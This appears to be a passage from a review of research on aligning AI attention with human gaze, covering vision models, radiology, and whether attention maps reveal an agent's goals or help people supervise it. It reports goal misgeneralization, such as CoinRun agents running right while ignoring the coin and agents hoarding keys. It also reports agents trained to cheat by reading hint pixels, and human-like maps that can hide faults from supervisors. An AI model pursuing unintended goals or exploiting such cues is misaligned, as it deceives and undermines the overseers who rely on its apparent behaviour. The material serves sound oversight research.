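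They conclude, more favourably, that gaze works best as a flexible hint. The ranking of the conditions supports this, and the loose guide also beat the stricter conditions with two other base models. But the stricter conditions used three-stage annotation and the loose guide used a single stage, which may account for part of the difference. The tests with other base models didn't include a version without gaze.

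After reinforcement learning, the loose guide no longer led in accuracy. Both versions reached 68.8 percent, and both moved closer to human gaze without being rewarded for it. A closer match can therefore result from learning the task rather than cause it. But learning the task doesn't always produce a close match. A model that went straight to reinforcement learning with reported points reached 66.7 percent with a match of only 0.60. It was more accurate than the version trained on every fixation but matched human gaze much less closely.

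After reinforcement learning, the guided model still cited better evidence than the unguided one, but it didn't answer more questions correctly. Another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged one randomly chosen point from each answer to 1,500 questions. The point was on or near its target in 84.1 percent of cases with gaze guidance and 79.8 percent without. Two people who rated a sample of 100 agreed with the AI judge 90 percent of the time.

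The match and the judge's ratings both concern locations that the model reports, which may differ from the parts of the image it relies on. The researchers show a few examples in which attention inside the model lands on a location as the model writes its coordinates, but they did not test whether the answer depends on that attention.

### Training the attention itself

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies photographs, to bring its internal attention closer to human fixation maps for 10,000 photographs. The maps approximate gaze from people's use of a computer mouse, and none of the viewers were experts at a task. Training changed only the model's attention layers, about a third of its parameters. A control model went through the same training with the maps shuffled between photographs.

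With correct maps, the model's match with human viewers rose on all five measures, above both the original and the shuffled control. The shuffled control rules out the possibility that any human-looking maps would have had the same effect on attention. Yet classification accuracy stayed the same, both on ordinary photographs and under distribution shift, which was tested with added noise, blur or weather effects and with ObjectNet, a set of objects in unusual positions and settings.

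However, the design made a change in accuracy unlikely. A second term in the loss penalized the model when its final summary of the image moved away from the original model's, and the layer that turns this summary into a class was frozen. The experiment is good evidence that attention maps can change a lot while the output hardly changes, but it can't show whether the model would have improved if it had been free to use what it now attended to.

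The same procedure failed on ResNet-50, a CNN. The model's correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that a transformer's attention is a separate part that training can adjust safely, and that a CNN has no such part. But Fel and colleagues' harmonizer improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so the failure may be due more to this procedure than to CNNs.

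The largest gains come from video. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) trained five vision-language models on about 33 hours of first-person video from people wearing eye trackers. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. An extra attention layer between the image encoder and the language model learned to match the wearer's gaze. Once trained, the models needed only the video, not gaze data.

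Their loss reverses the KL divergence used in the robot studies. It is Σ A · ln(A / H), where A is the model's attention and H is the gaze map, so it penalizes attention to places the person ignored most heavily. In the Breakout example, agent A's heavy attention to the points display lowered the usual KL by 0.10, but it raises this version by 0.68.

Pani and Yang scored each description from its similarity in meaning to a reference text, with 1 as a perfect score. Gaze training raised the scores for predicting the future by 0.09 to 0.10 in all five models, and the scores for describing the present by 0.05 to 0.07. The share of the model's ten most-attended patches that fell within the wearer's gaze rose from 42 to 68 percent. They also tried several variations on one of the models, OpenFlamingo:

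| Version | Score for predicting the future |
|---|---|
| Original, no gaze | 0.653 |
| Gaze-VLM design with gaze weight set to zero | 0.632 |
| Original with two extra attention layers | 0.670 |
| Gaze map from a single point | 0.651 |
| Gaze drawn onto the images | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates supplied as text | 0.702 |
| Gaze map combining 200 milliseconds | 0.751 |

The extra layers explain little of the gain. Adding a loss that concentrates attention isn't enough either, because a map made from a single gaze point gave no benefit. A single point can come from the middle of an eye movement, and this form of KL heavily penalizes attention outside the small bump around that point. When Pani and Yang used a narrower bump, the score fell further, to 0.621.

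These results count against general regularization as the explanation, but Pani and Yang didn't test gaze shuffled between clips. People wearing a camera may look at similar parts of the frame in many clips, and shuffled gaze would preserve that habit while removing the connection to the object in view. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on looking at the right thing.

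Richer annotation could also explain part of the improvement. GPT-4V wrote the reference descriptions, and in a small check, 74 percent of them accurately mentioned what the wearer was looking at. A gaze map therefore partly labels where the objects named in the text are, and a box around the object in the wearer's hand might have provided the same information. With single images instead of video, gaze training raised the score for describing an activity by only 0.012. Most of the benefit apparently comes from following what a person attends to over time, from which a model can learn more about the person's intentions than about how to interpret a picture.

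Without further training, the same models kept an advantage of 0.05 to 0.09 in predicting the future on EGTEA+, a separate collection of cooking videos. Every model's advantage was slightly smaller than on the original videos. Masks in Viviano and colleagues' X-ray tests helped only under distribution shift, but here, as with the robots, most of the benefit was present without it.

### Radiologists' gaze

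Medical images are an obvious source of better evidence, because the signs of disease can be small and images from another hospital provide a natural test. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used recordings of five radiologists and three trainees who each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, they made a copy of the X-ray that was dark wherever the reader hadn't looked. They trained seven kinds of network on these copies to grade lung disease, then retrained the final layers on normal X-rays. They tested 910 trained models.

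Training with one reader's gaze raised F1 by an average of 1.9 points on 2,897 new X-rays, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. Gaze from three to eight readers raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 points. Kittisut and colleagues then tested the models on two outside collections without retraining them. On one, the eight-reader models had an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.688 without gaze, and smaller groups of readers also helped. On the other, no group made a significant difference, and models trained with a single reader's gaze did worse on average than models without gaze. The reader whose gaze helped most on the original test ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

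Other recordings also suggest that one expert's gaze is a narrow sample. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays. Their gaze paths correlated at only 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, although their overall attention maps looked very similar.

Better evidence is only one possible reason for the gain in *GazeRIB*. Gaze training updated the whole network, while the models without gaze had only their final layers trained, and Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from this additional training. Adding readers also uncovers more of the image, from 21 percent for one reader to 45 percent for all eight, so larger groups may have done better because their masks hid less of the disease. Larger groups also supplied more training copies, although five radiologists supplied 68 percent more than three trainees and produced a slightly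 smaller gain. Training the whole network on the same X-rays, with the masks shuffled between patients, would separate these possibilities.

The effect also depended on the type of network. With eight readers, the five CNNs gained 8 to 15 points of F1, one transformer hardly changed and the other got worse on every measure. By contrast, Knights found that gaze training harmed a CNN but did little or no harm to a transformer. Neither design seems to benefit consistently from gaze, and how researchers apply it probably matters more than the type of network.

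Another approach keeps the order in which a radiologist looked. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called GazeWorld to use the places a radiologist has already looked at to predict its own internal description of the next one. The network also learns to predict its descriptions of all the places the radiologist skipped. At test time it needs only the image.

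GazeWorld and EGMA both started from the same model, MedCLIP, and used the same gaze data, which EGMA turns into maps of where radiologists looked. On CheXpert, a large outside collection of chest X-rays, the AUC with 1 percent of the labels available was 0.747 for MedCLIP, 0.712 for EGMA and 0.784 for GazeWorld. With all the labels, it was 0.856, 0.855 and 0.876. Both gaze-trained models learned from where radiologists looked, so that alone can't explain GazeWorld's advantage. The order of the fixations may have helped, or the prediction task may have taught the network more about chest X-rays, including the parts nobody looked at.

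A small amount of gaze data can add useful information to ordinary labels and reports. In *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), gaze for 1,711 samples, about 0.7 percent of the training data, improved several scores for automatically written X-ray reports by 0.6 to 1.5 points. In *FG-CXR* (2024), a report-writing model trained on radiologists' gaze did better than the same model trained on hand-drawn outlines of the anatomy, so the gaze contained something the outlines lacked. But an outline of a lung includes a lot of healthy tissue, so comparing gaze with boxes around the disease itself, like those in Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia images, would be a harder test.

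## Does looking at the same things mean wanting the same things?

If an agent's attention matches an expert's gaze, a developer may hope that the agent also shares the expert's goal. That would follow only if gaze revealed people's goals and an agent with similar attention had the same goal. Psychologists have tested the link between gaze and goals in people for decades. For agents, part of the answer follows from how researchers calculate saliency maps.

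### Working out a person's task from their eyes

In an experiment published in English in 1967, the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded a single observer's eye movements over a painting of a man walking into a family's room. The observer looked at the painting for three minutes at a time, each time with a different question to answer. The recordings differed so much that it seemed possible to infer the question from the eye movements.

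In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe tried to identify people's tasks from their eye movements and failed. As Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) describe, each viewer had one of four tasks: to memorize a picture, work out which decade it came from, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were. A program used the eye movements to identify the picture and the viewer more often than chance, but it couldn't identify the task. Human judges who examined the recordings couldn't either.

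Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same recordings with a different algorithm and did find a signal of the viewer's task. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* also recovered the task from these recordings, using more powerful algorithms. Borji and Itti also ran their own experiment, in which 21 people viewed 15 scenes with Yarbus's seven questions. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the original experiment with 144 people, using Yarbus's painting.

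| Recordings | Number of tasks | Correct (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues' data, reanalysed by Borji and Itti | 4 | 34.1 | 25.0 |
| Borji and Itti, 15 scenes | 7 | 24.2 | 14.3 |
| Fačevicová and colleagues, one painting | 7 | 51.7 | 14.3 |

All three results are better than chance, but in Borji and Itti's experiment the program was still wrong three times out of four. Fačevicová and colleagues probably did better because they used only one picture, which they divided by hand into seven regions, such as the furniture, the children and the visitor. Their program received the share of time each person spent looking at each region. People estimating how long the visitor had been away looked at him more than half the time, and those estimating ages almost ignored the furniture. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the program may also have relied on changes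 in gaze as people grew familiar with the painting.

The program's mistakes matter more for the comparison with agents because they show that two people could divide their time among the regions in the same way while trying to find out different things. The program often confused people who were memorizing clothes with people who were estimating ages, because both groups looked mainly at the figures. Smaller regions that separated faces from clothes might have helped it tell the groups apart.

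Each of these programs also chose from a short list of tasks drawn up by the researchers. Accuracy depends heavily on the list. Borji and colleagues cite another study, with four tasks, in which accuracy was above 80 percent. A supervisor who suspects that an agent has the wrong goal has no such list, and the agent's goal may be one that nobody thought of.

### Gaze as evidence of what a person wants

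Gaze is much more informative when it only has to show which object a person means. In the robot system *Gaze2Act*, the user wears glasses that track gaze, looks at an object and says a keyword. The system outlines the object in the view from the glasses, finds the same object in the robot's own camera image, and marks it there for the robot's policy. The spoken instruction can then be as vague as "pick up the outlined object".

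In ten tasks with 50 trials each, the gaze-guided robot chose the intended object 93.0 percent of the time. A version of the same policy that used only language chose it 33.6 percent of the time, and two others that used language to mark the target chose it 60.6 and 68.0 percent of the time, even though all three received the most specific description available. Gaze helped most when the candidates were hard to describe. Among similar pieces of bread, the language-only policy chose correctly in 28 percent of trials and the gaze-guided one in 98 percent. With cups that were easier to describe, one of the language-based systems did slightly better than gaze, at 96 percent against 92. When the user changed targets after the robot had started moving, the gaze-guided robot completed the new task in only 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two systems that used language to mark the target.

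These users were pointing with their eyes, and the keyword signaled when the system should treat a look as a command. *Advancing eye movement analysis* and its predecessors attempted the harder task of inferring a purpose from ordinary looking. *Gaze2Act* acknowledges that gaze can drift or explore in ways unrelated to the intended action.

Researchers have also tried to infer from gaze which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. Developers use such preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The model's probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

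P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze features, such as how long a reader would spend on each word, to reward models. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the best version raised accuracy from 65.5 to 71.5 percent on one set of human preferences and from 53.3 to 62.4 percent on another. On a third benchmark, a reward model based on Mistral 7B improved from 41.2 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, to 60.5 percent.

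These gains provide little evidence about whether a person's gaze reveals what they want, because nobody recorded the eye movements of the people who stated the preferences. A separate network predicted the gaze from the text of the question and answer, so it would have produced the same gaze features for two people with opposite preferences. The features may have helped by marking important words, or by adding what the gaze network had learned about language. The extra layers that process the features may also have contributed to the gains.

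Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, did record the people who stated the preferences. Online workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice while a webcam estimated where they were looking and a website logged their mouse movements. In 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers, models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64.2 percent. It reached 62.7 percent without gaze and 60.9 percent without the mouse.

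Adding gaze to the mouse data therefore raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Even the 64.2 percent is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. With all the features, accuracy was 60.7 percent. They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, whose answers an AI judge scored out of 10. Training raised the average score by 0.35 when the predictions left out gaze, but by only 0.19 when they included it. Webcams are imprecise, so a laboratory eye tracker might do better.

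Looking time is also ambiguous. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked, but a reader can also spend a long time on an answer because it is confusing or looks wrong. Telling whether they liked it requires more evidence. When Saran and colleagues used gaze to help an agent learn a reward function, that evidence came from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The agent could use gaze to identify which objects mattered and the ranking to learn whether to seek or avoid them.

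### Opposite policies with the same map

A perturbation map has the same gap, and a short calculation proves it. The map's score at each location is S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖², where u(I) and u(I′) are the policy's outputs before and after blurring. Now take a second policy whose outputs are always the negative of the first policy's. Its score at the same location is

½‖−u(I) + u(I′)‖² = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖² = S

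because reversing the sign of every difference doesn't change its square. This holds at every location in every frame, so the two policies have identical maps.

In a game with two actions, left and right, the numbers might look like this when the researcher blurs the ball:

| | Original policy | Negated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, normal frame | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Outputs, ball blurred | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
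| Change | (1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Saliency score S | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of moving left, normal frame | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If the ball is on the left, the original policy usually moves towards it and the negated policy usually moves away. On the same frames, both have identical gaze-match scores with any expert, under either CC or KL.

Attention weights have the same problem. A programmer can negate a policy's outputs just by reversing the sign of the numbers in the network's last layer. The earlier layers don't change, so neither do any attention weights in them or the map of internal activity that GABRIL trains to resemble human gaze. Grad-CAM's map for a given action generally does change, because Grad-CAM discards negative values.

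A gradient map that keeps its signs could in principle distinguish what an agent seeks from what it avoids, but the signs are hard to interpret. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) drew signed maps for an agent in the platform game CoinRun. Buzzsaws, which the agent has to avoid, sometimes appeared to increase the value it assigned to a scene. The researchers therefore considered only the size of each influence, as the squared score does.

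### When a match could still be evidence

The calculation proves that a gaze match doesn't entail a shared goal. A match could still be evidence of one, because nobody makes agents by reversing the signs in a trained network, and real agents learn their attention and behaviour together. An agent rewarded for missing the ball might wait in a corner, and would then depend on the ball much less than an agent that tries to hit it. Guo and colleagues' agents also came to depend on different objects when the discount factor changed how much they valued later rewards.

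How strongly a gaze match indicates the intended goal depends on how often agents with other goals match just as well. Suppose half of the trained agents have the intended goal. If 80 percent of those agents have a high gaze match, and so do 40 percent of the others, then an agent with a high match has the intended goal with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent. If 80 percent of both groups have a high match, the probability stays at 50 percent.

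An agent that always did the opposite of what its developers wanted would score badly in training, and the developers would notice. The unintended goals that survive training earn nearly as much reward as the intended one. Agents with such goals have to deal with most of the same obstacles and objects as the expert, so they are likely to behave similarly and attend to similar things.

An agent can also pursue the intended goal and fail through lack of skill. Guo and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost despite attending to it, but it may have had the same goal as a human player.

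### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun provides the best-known example of an unintended goal that survives training. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

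This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent rewarded in training for the intended goal competently pursues an unintended one in new situations. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour and the same reward.

Gaze would have been a poor way to tell these goals apart during training. A person playing for the coin would watch the enemies and obstacles for most of the level, and an agent trying to go right has to respond to them too. The person would look at the coin at the end, but the coin is next to the wall, and the blur in a gaze map could easily cover both. An agent that depended on the wall could therefore match the person's gaze quite well. Even an agent whose map was centred exactly on the coin might be using it only to mark the end of the level.

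Moving the coin separates the two goals because they then lead to different actions. Another test is to remove the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared 950 images with and without a coin and found that the coin made no significant difference to the agent's estimate of how much reward lay ahead. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Their saliency maps partly supported this result by highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers said the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin.

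The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach it, as these maps might suggest. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The maps came from the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned simply to move right. The maps couldn't show that, because their bright spots mark objects and moving right isn't an object.

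When 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. The other 98 percent of levels were unchanged, so a gaze match measured on those levels might stay almost the same even though the agent's goal had changed.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. A human player would also look at the keys and the inventory, but in order to open chests,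 so in this game an agent can attend to the right objects and still have the wrong one as its goal.

### Identifying goals from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and its overall probability is

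P(τ | goal-directed) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

summed over all the goals under consideration. The other is that the agent was following a fixed set of reactions to whatever was in front of it, and its probability is a similar sum over sets of reactions. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation, its goal has misgeneralized. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal in proportion to P(τ | R) · P(R).

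The researchers tested this on simulated paths through a small grid. The method gave a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and 7 percent to one that had memorized a single route and otherwise wandered at random. It needs a list of possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. But it uses only behaviour, so a gaze match would be independent evidence.

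A simpler way to measure goals is to offer an agent two objects and record which one it reaches first. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had only one target, while others learned to reach one object and then trained on another, so the researchers could see whether the earlier goal persisted. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

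The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even for pairs of objects they had never encountered. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the formula from reward modelling, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability of choosing one object over the other. For pairs left out when they calculated the scores, the formula correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time.

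The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training history. After the second stage, agents often still preferred a colour or shape from the first target, even when the second target didn't have it. If both targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

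This makes a gaze match measured at the end of training harder to interpret. Suppose two agents finish by learning to reach a black ring, but one previously learned to reach a red cross and the other a blue diamond. In a maze that contains only the ring, both depend on the ring and might match a person's gaze equally well. In a maze with a cross and a diamond instead, they might go to different objects. Brown and Young developed a model that predicts such choices from the sequence of training targets, so a developer may learn more from an agent's training history than from its attention on the final task.

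Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Part of that difference may come from how each game draws its objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent's apparent preferences can therefore also reflect what it can detect.

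### Measuring gaze and goals in the same agents

Guo and colleagues compared agents' attention with human gaze but didn't test which goals the agents would pursue in altered games. Langosco and colleagues and Brown and Young tested goals through behaviour, without human gaze. An experiment that combined the two approaches could use CoinRun:

1. **Record people with different goals.** Ask one group of skilled players to get the coin and another to reach the end of the level. Track their gaze on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, and on levels where it is somewhere else.
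2. **Train agents that differ in their goals.** Place the coin randomly in 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the training levels, and train about 100 agents for each percentage with different random seeds. Keep only agents that do well on ordinary levels.
3. **Measure the gaze match.** Make perturbation maps of every agent's policy on the same frames from ordinary levels. Compare them with the gaze of each group of players, and report the scores of a central blob and an untrained network on the same frames.
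4. **Measure the goal.** Move the coin and record how often each agent collects it. Subtract the rate at which the agent would run into an invisible coin by accident.
5. **Compare the two measures.** Among agents with the same percentage of random coins, check whether those with a closer gaze match to the coin-seeking players collect the moved coin more often.

The recordings from the first step could answer much of the question before anyone trains an agent. If the two groups of players look at the same things on ordinary levels, comparing an agent's gaze with theirs on those levels can't show which group's goal the agent shares.

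The number of agents matters because chance differences in training alone can change an agent's goal. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with ten agents would almost certainly miss such a case. Experiments also need to account for accidental collections. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time.

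Comparing agents trained with the same percentage of random coins avoids a misleading correlation. Random coins could make agents both more likely to seek the coin and more attentive to it, so the two would rise together across the whole experiment. A developer who already knew how the agents had trained would then learn nothing more about their goals from their gaze.

A second round could test whether gaze supervision changes goals. The researchers would train three new groups of agents only on levels with the coin at the end: one with the coin-seeking players' gaze, one with the same gaze shuffled between frames, and one with no gaze. If the first group collected the moved coin more often than the other two, the gaze would have provided information about the goal that the reward in those levels did not. This test is demanding because the coin is next to the wall in training. Repeating it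 with the coin a short distance from the wall would show whether the blur in the gaze maps was the obstacle.

The result is useful only if the gaze match comes from ordinary levels, where the coin is in its usual place. Once the coin has moved, anyone can see which way the agent runs, so an eye tracker is unnecessary.

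## Does human-like attention help people supervise agents?

A supervisor can't always run a test like moving the coin before deciding whether to let an agent act. A map of the agent's attention is quicker to check, and it seems easiest to interpret when it resembles what a person would look at. But the map is useful only if it helps people predict what the agent will do or notice that something is wrong with the agent. If it just makes them trust the agent more, supervision could get worse.

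### Spotting an agent that reads hints

Greydanus and colleagues ran an early test with agents they had trained to cheat. At the top of each Atari frame they added "hint pixels", whose brightness indicated the move that a strong expert agent would most likely make. One set of agents learned to copy the expert with these hints. A control set received hint pixels with random values, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both sets reached average scores at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

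They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 15 chose the agent that read the hints. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the hint-reading agent. Each time, five couldn't tell. Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought the hint-reading agent was using the ball, and afterwards 21 thought it was using the hint pixels.

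The maps clearly helped, although 13 students still didn't pick the right agent. Everyone watched the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. The students also had a sound agent for comparison, which a supervisor usually lacks, and the hints were visible dots with no role in Breakout.

This experiment supports showing people faithful maps rather than human-like ones. The students changed their minds because the cheating agent's map looked wrong to them. If its map had been bright only on the ball, they would have had no reason to reconsider.

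### Finding faults nobody has described

A supervisor usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers that relied on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched the classifier's answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85 percent of the time.

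In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible planted cues. Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method that reduces noise. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

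| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the maps lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier, even with a warning. The median fell below the middle only among people given both a warning and TCAV scores, and TCAV works only if someone has named the cue beforehand.

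Comparing the maps directly suggests why people struggled. On X-rays without the hospital tag, the maps had no tag to highlight, and those of the faulty models gave little sign of a problem. When the tag was present, maps often highlighted it even for sound models that didn't depend on it. A supervisor looking for odd bright spots would therefore miss some faults and raise false alarms. The students in the Breakout study had an easier task because the hint pixels were in every frame.

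*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. But it scores the methods themselves, so people might still overlook what the methods reveal.

Results on predicting a model's behaviour are also mixed. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps helped people learn which features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output on new images. The maps were more useful in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used images that tend to fool classifiers. There, they helped people catch the classifier's errors, and helped more than example images did.

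Folke and colleagues had found earlier that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions the way they do, and they used the maps to disrupt that assumption. A map that closely resembles human attention would probably reinforce it, which would be harmful when the AI works differently.

### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

Explanations often increase people's trust, whether or not they improve their judgement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Users rated their trust in the software at an average of 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The researchers concluded that this trust was misplaced. One user described the explanations as "the confirmation for me".

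*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised people's trust and their sense that they understood the AI. Both measures were self-ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also used self-ratings, asking 65 graduate students whether saliency maps explained a decision sufficiently and whether they trusted the classification. Someone can rate both highly and still miss an error.

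A better measure is false trust, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of answers judged correct that are incorrect. If a user accepts 40 answers and 10 are wrong, the false trust is 25 percent. In this study of language models, with 25 people per condition, explanations led people to accept more answers as correct. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. A heatmap of an agent's attention has no obvious equivalent of a point against, unless it also marks what the agent is ignoring.

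These studies didn't vary how human-like an explanation was. The closest experiment is an older one, in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), which used heatmaps that people had rated as easy or hard to interpret. The 209 participants worked with an AI that either screened body shapes for obesity, an easy task for people, or judged drowsiness from faces, a harder one. Some participants saw no heatmaps.

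In the drowsiness task, when people had to accept or reject the AI's answers, showing a map lowered trust, but trust was higher when the map was easier to interpret. The researchers suggest that maps that were easier to interpret may have made the AI seem more human. But people who reported more confidence in the AI's competence accepted fewer of its answers in this task, so trust ratings predicted behaviour poorly. The more interpretable maps also came from differently trained networks, although the analysis accounted for the AI's accuracy. A map that is easy to interpret also doesn't necessarily match anyone's gaze.

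### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against using plausibility to choose or improve explainable AI (XAI) methods. They worry most about misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations for wrong answers. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap centred on a tumour may accept the AI's wrong grade for it.

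Their argument about accuracy can be put in a formula. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h, whether or not the AI is right about that case. The person accepts the AI's answer with probability t when it is right and f when it is wrong, and otherwise uses their own answer. Together, their accuracy is

team = a·t + h·[a(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

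Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person is right 80 percent of the time. If the AI's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the person might accept 70 percent of both and answer the rest themselves. Team accuracy is then 87 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. If the person instead accepts 95 percent of right answers and only 40 percent of wrong ones, team accuracy rises to 94 percent. Whenever the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, team accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's, so the team can't do better than its better member.

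Plausible maps therefore help only if they are more plausible when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Earlier work by Jin and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. In two medical imaging tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. In another analysis of brain-tumour scans, plausibility correlated with prediction quality at about 0.3 to 0.4, which would be of some use to a doctor.

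Jin and colleagues also analysed decisions by 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from MRI scans. The doctors made an initial judgement, saw the AI's answer with a heatmap, and made a final decision. They rated how well the heatmap fitted their own clinical judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't. This gap may partly reflect doctors who had already chosen the same grade as the AI and so found the heatmap more convincing. The study couldn't separate these doctors from those who accepted the AI's advice, but higher ratings still went with agreement after adjusting for how easy each case was.

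Finally, they compared 16 saliency methods on brain-tumour scans. The methods whose maps fell most within the tumour outlines drawn by people also produced the most misleading explanations. This is partly because a method that nearly always highlights the tumour will also highlight it when the model is wrong. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues say it is unknown whether the pattern would hold among equally faithful ones.

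### Making a map more human-like without changing the model

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether making maps more human-like makes them less faithful. They took a method similar to Grad-CAM and tuned eight numbers in it so that its maps resembled human attention as closely as possible. They did not change the models, so a closer match could come only from how the method drew the maps.

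Two tests measured faithfulness. The deletion test removed parts of the image, starting where the map was brightest, and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. The insertion test added those parts to a blank image and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose.

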